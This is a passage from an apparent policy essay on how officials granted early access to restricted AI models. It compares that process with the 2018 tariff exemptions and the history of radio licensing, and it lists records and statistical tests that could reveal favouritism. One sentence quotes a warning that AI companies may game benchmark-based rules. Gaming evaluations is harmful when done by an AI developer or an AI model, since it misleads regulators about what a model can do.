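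Companies also have reasons to press for rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, says in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". But Siméon Campos, a founder, warns in the same article that if the rules rely on benchmarks, AI companies may find ways to game them.

Critics can reply that temporary powers tend to last. People proposed charging for radio licences as early as 1927, but Congress did not allow auctions until 1993. Hazlett attributes the delay to the fact that the hearings suited both sides. Broadcasters were protected from new competitors, and politicians kept their influence over broadcasters. He thinks this is also why Congress left television and radio out of the 1993 reform. Organisations with early access to an AI model may similarly prefer a short list of users, and officials may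 like being able to change it.

The tariff exemptions support the critics in another way, because they were temporary and importers had to keep asking for them while the tariffs stayed in force. According to GAO, the trade office did not extend 75% of the exemptions it had granted. Approved organisations were in a similar position because the commerce secretary could change the June list at any time.

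The two tariff programmes also suggest that time alone doesn't turn improvisation into fair rules. Both began in 2018 under the same president, and officials had to improvise in both. Political money seems not to have mattered in the programme that had public files and an inspector general from early on. As far as outsiders know, the AI framework had neither safeguard, so they couldn't check whether it had developed fair rules.

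### Records that would settle the question

If officials kept and released the right records, researchers could test access to AI models much as they tested the tariffs.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Every application, including informal requests | Who asked for access and never got an answer |
| Each decision and the reason for it | Whether officials treated similar applicants alike |
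| The dates of application and decision | Whether some applicants waited longer than others |
| Meetings and calls with applicants | Who could argue their case in private |
| Test results for each restricted model | Whether officials treated equally capable models alike |

Researchers could match these records with public data on donations, lobbying and company size. Some details, such as which hospitals failed a security check, might help attackers, so officials could publish only totals and give the complete files to an inspector general.

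The refusals matter most in judging whether officials showed favouritism. The public knows roughly how many organisations were on the June list, but not how many applied. Officials were generous if they accepted 100 of 110 applicants, but if 5,000 applied, they were very selective and their reasons matter a great deal.

Statistics could detect favouritism only in a fairly large programme. Suppose officials approve 60% of the applicants with political connections and 50% of equally qualified applicants without them. Researchers would need nearly 400 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the rates were 80% and 50%, about 40 from each group would be enough. OpenAI's first 20 partners for GPT-5.6 were too few for statistics to detect any but the most blatant bias. For a list that short, an independent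 reviewer would have to read the reason for each decision.
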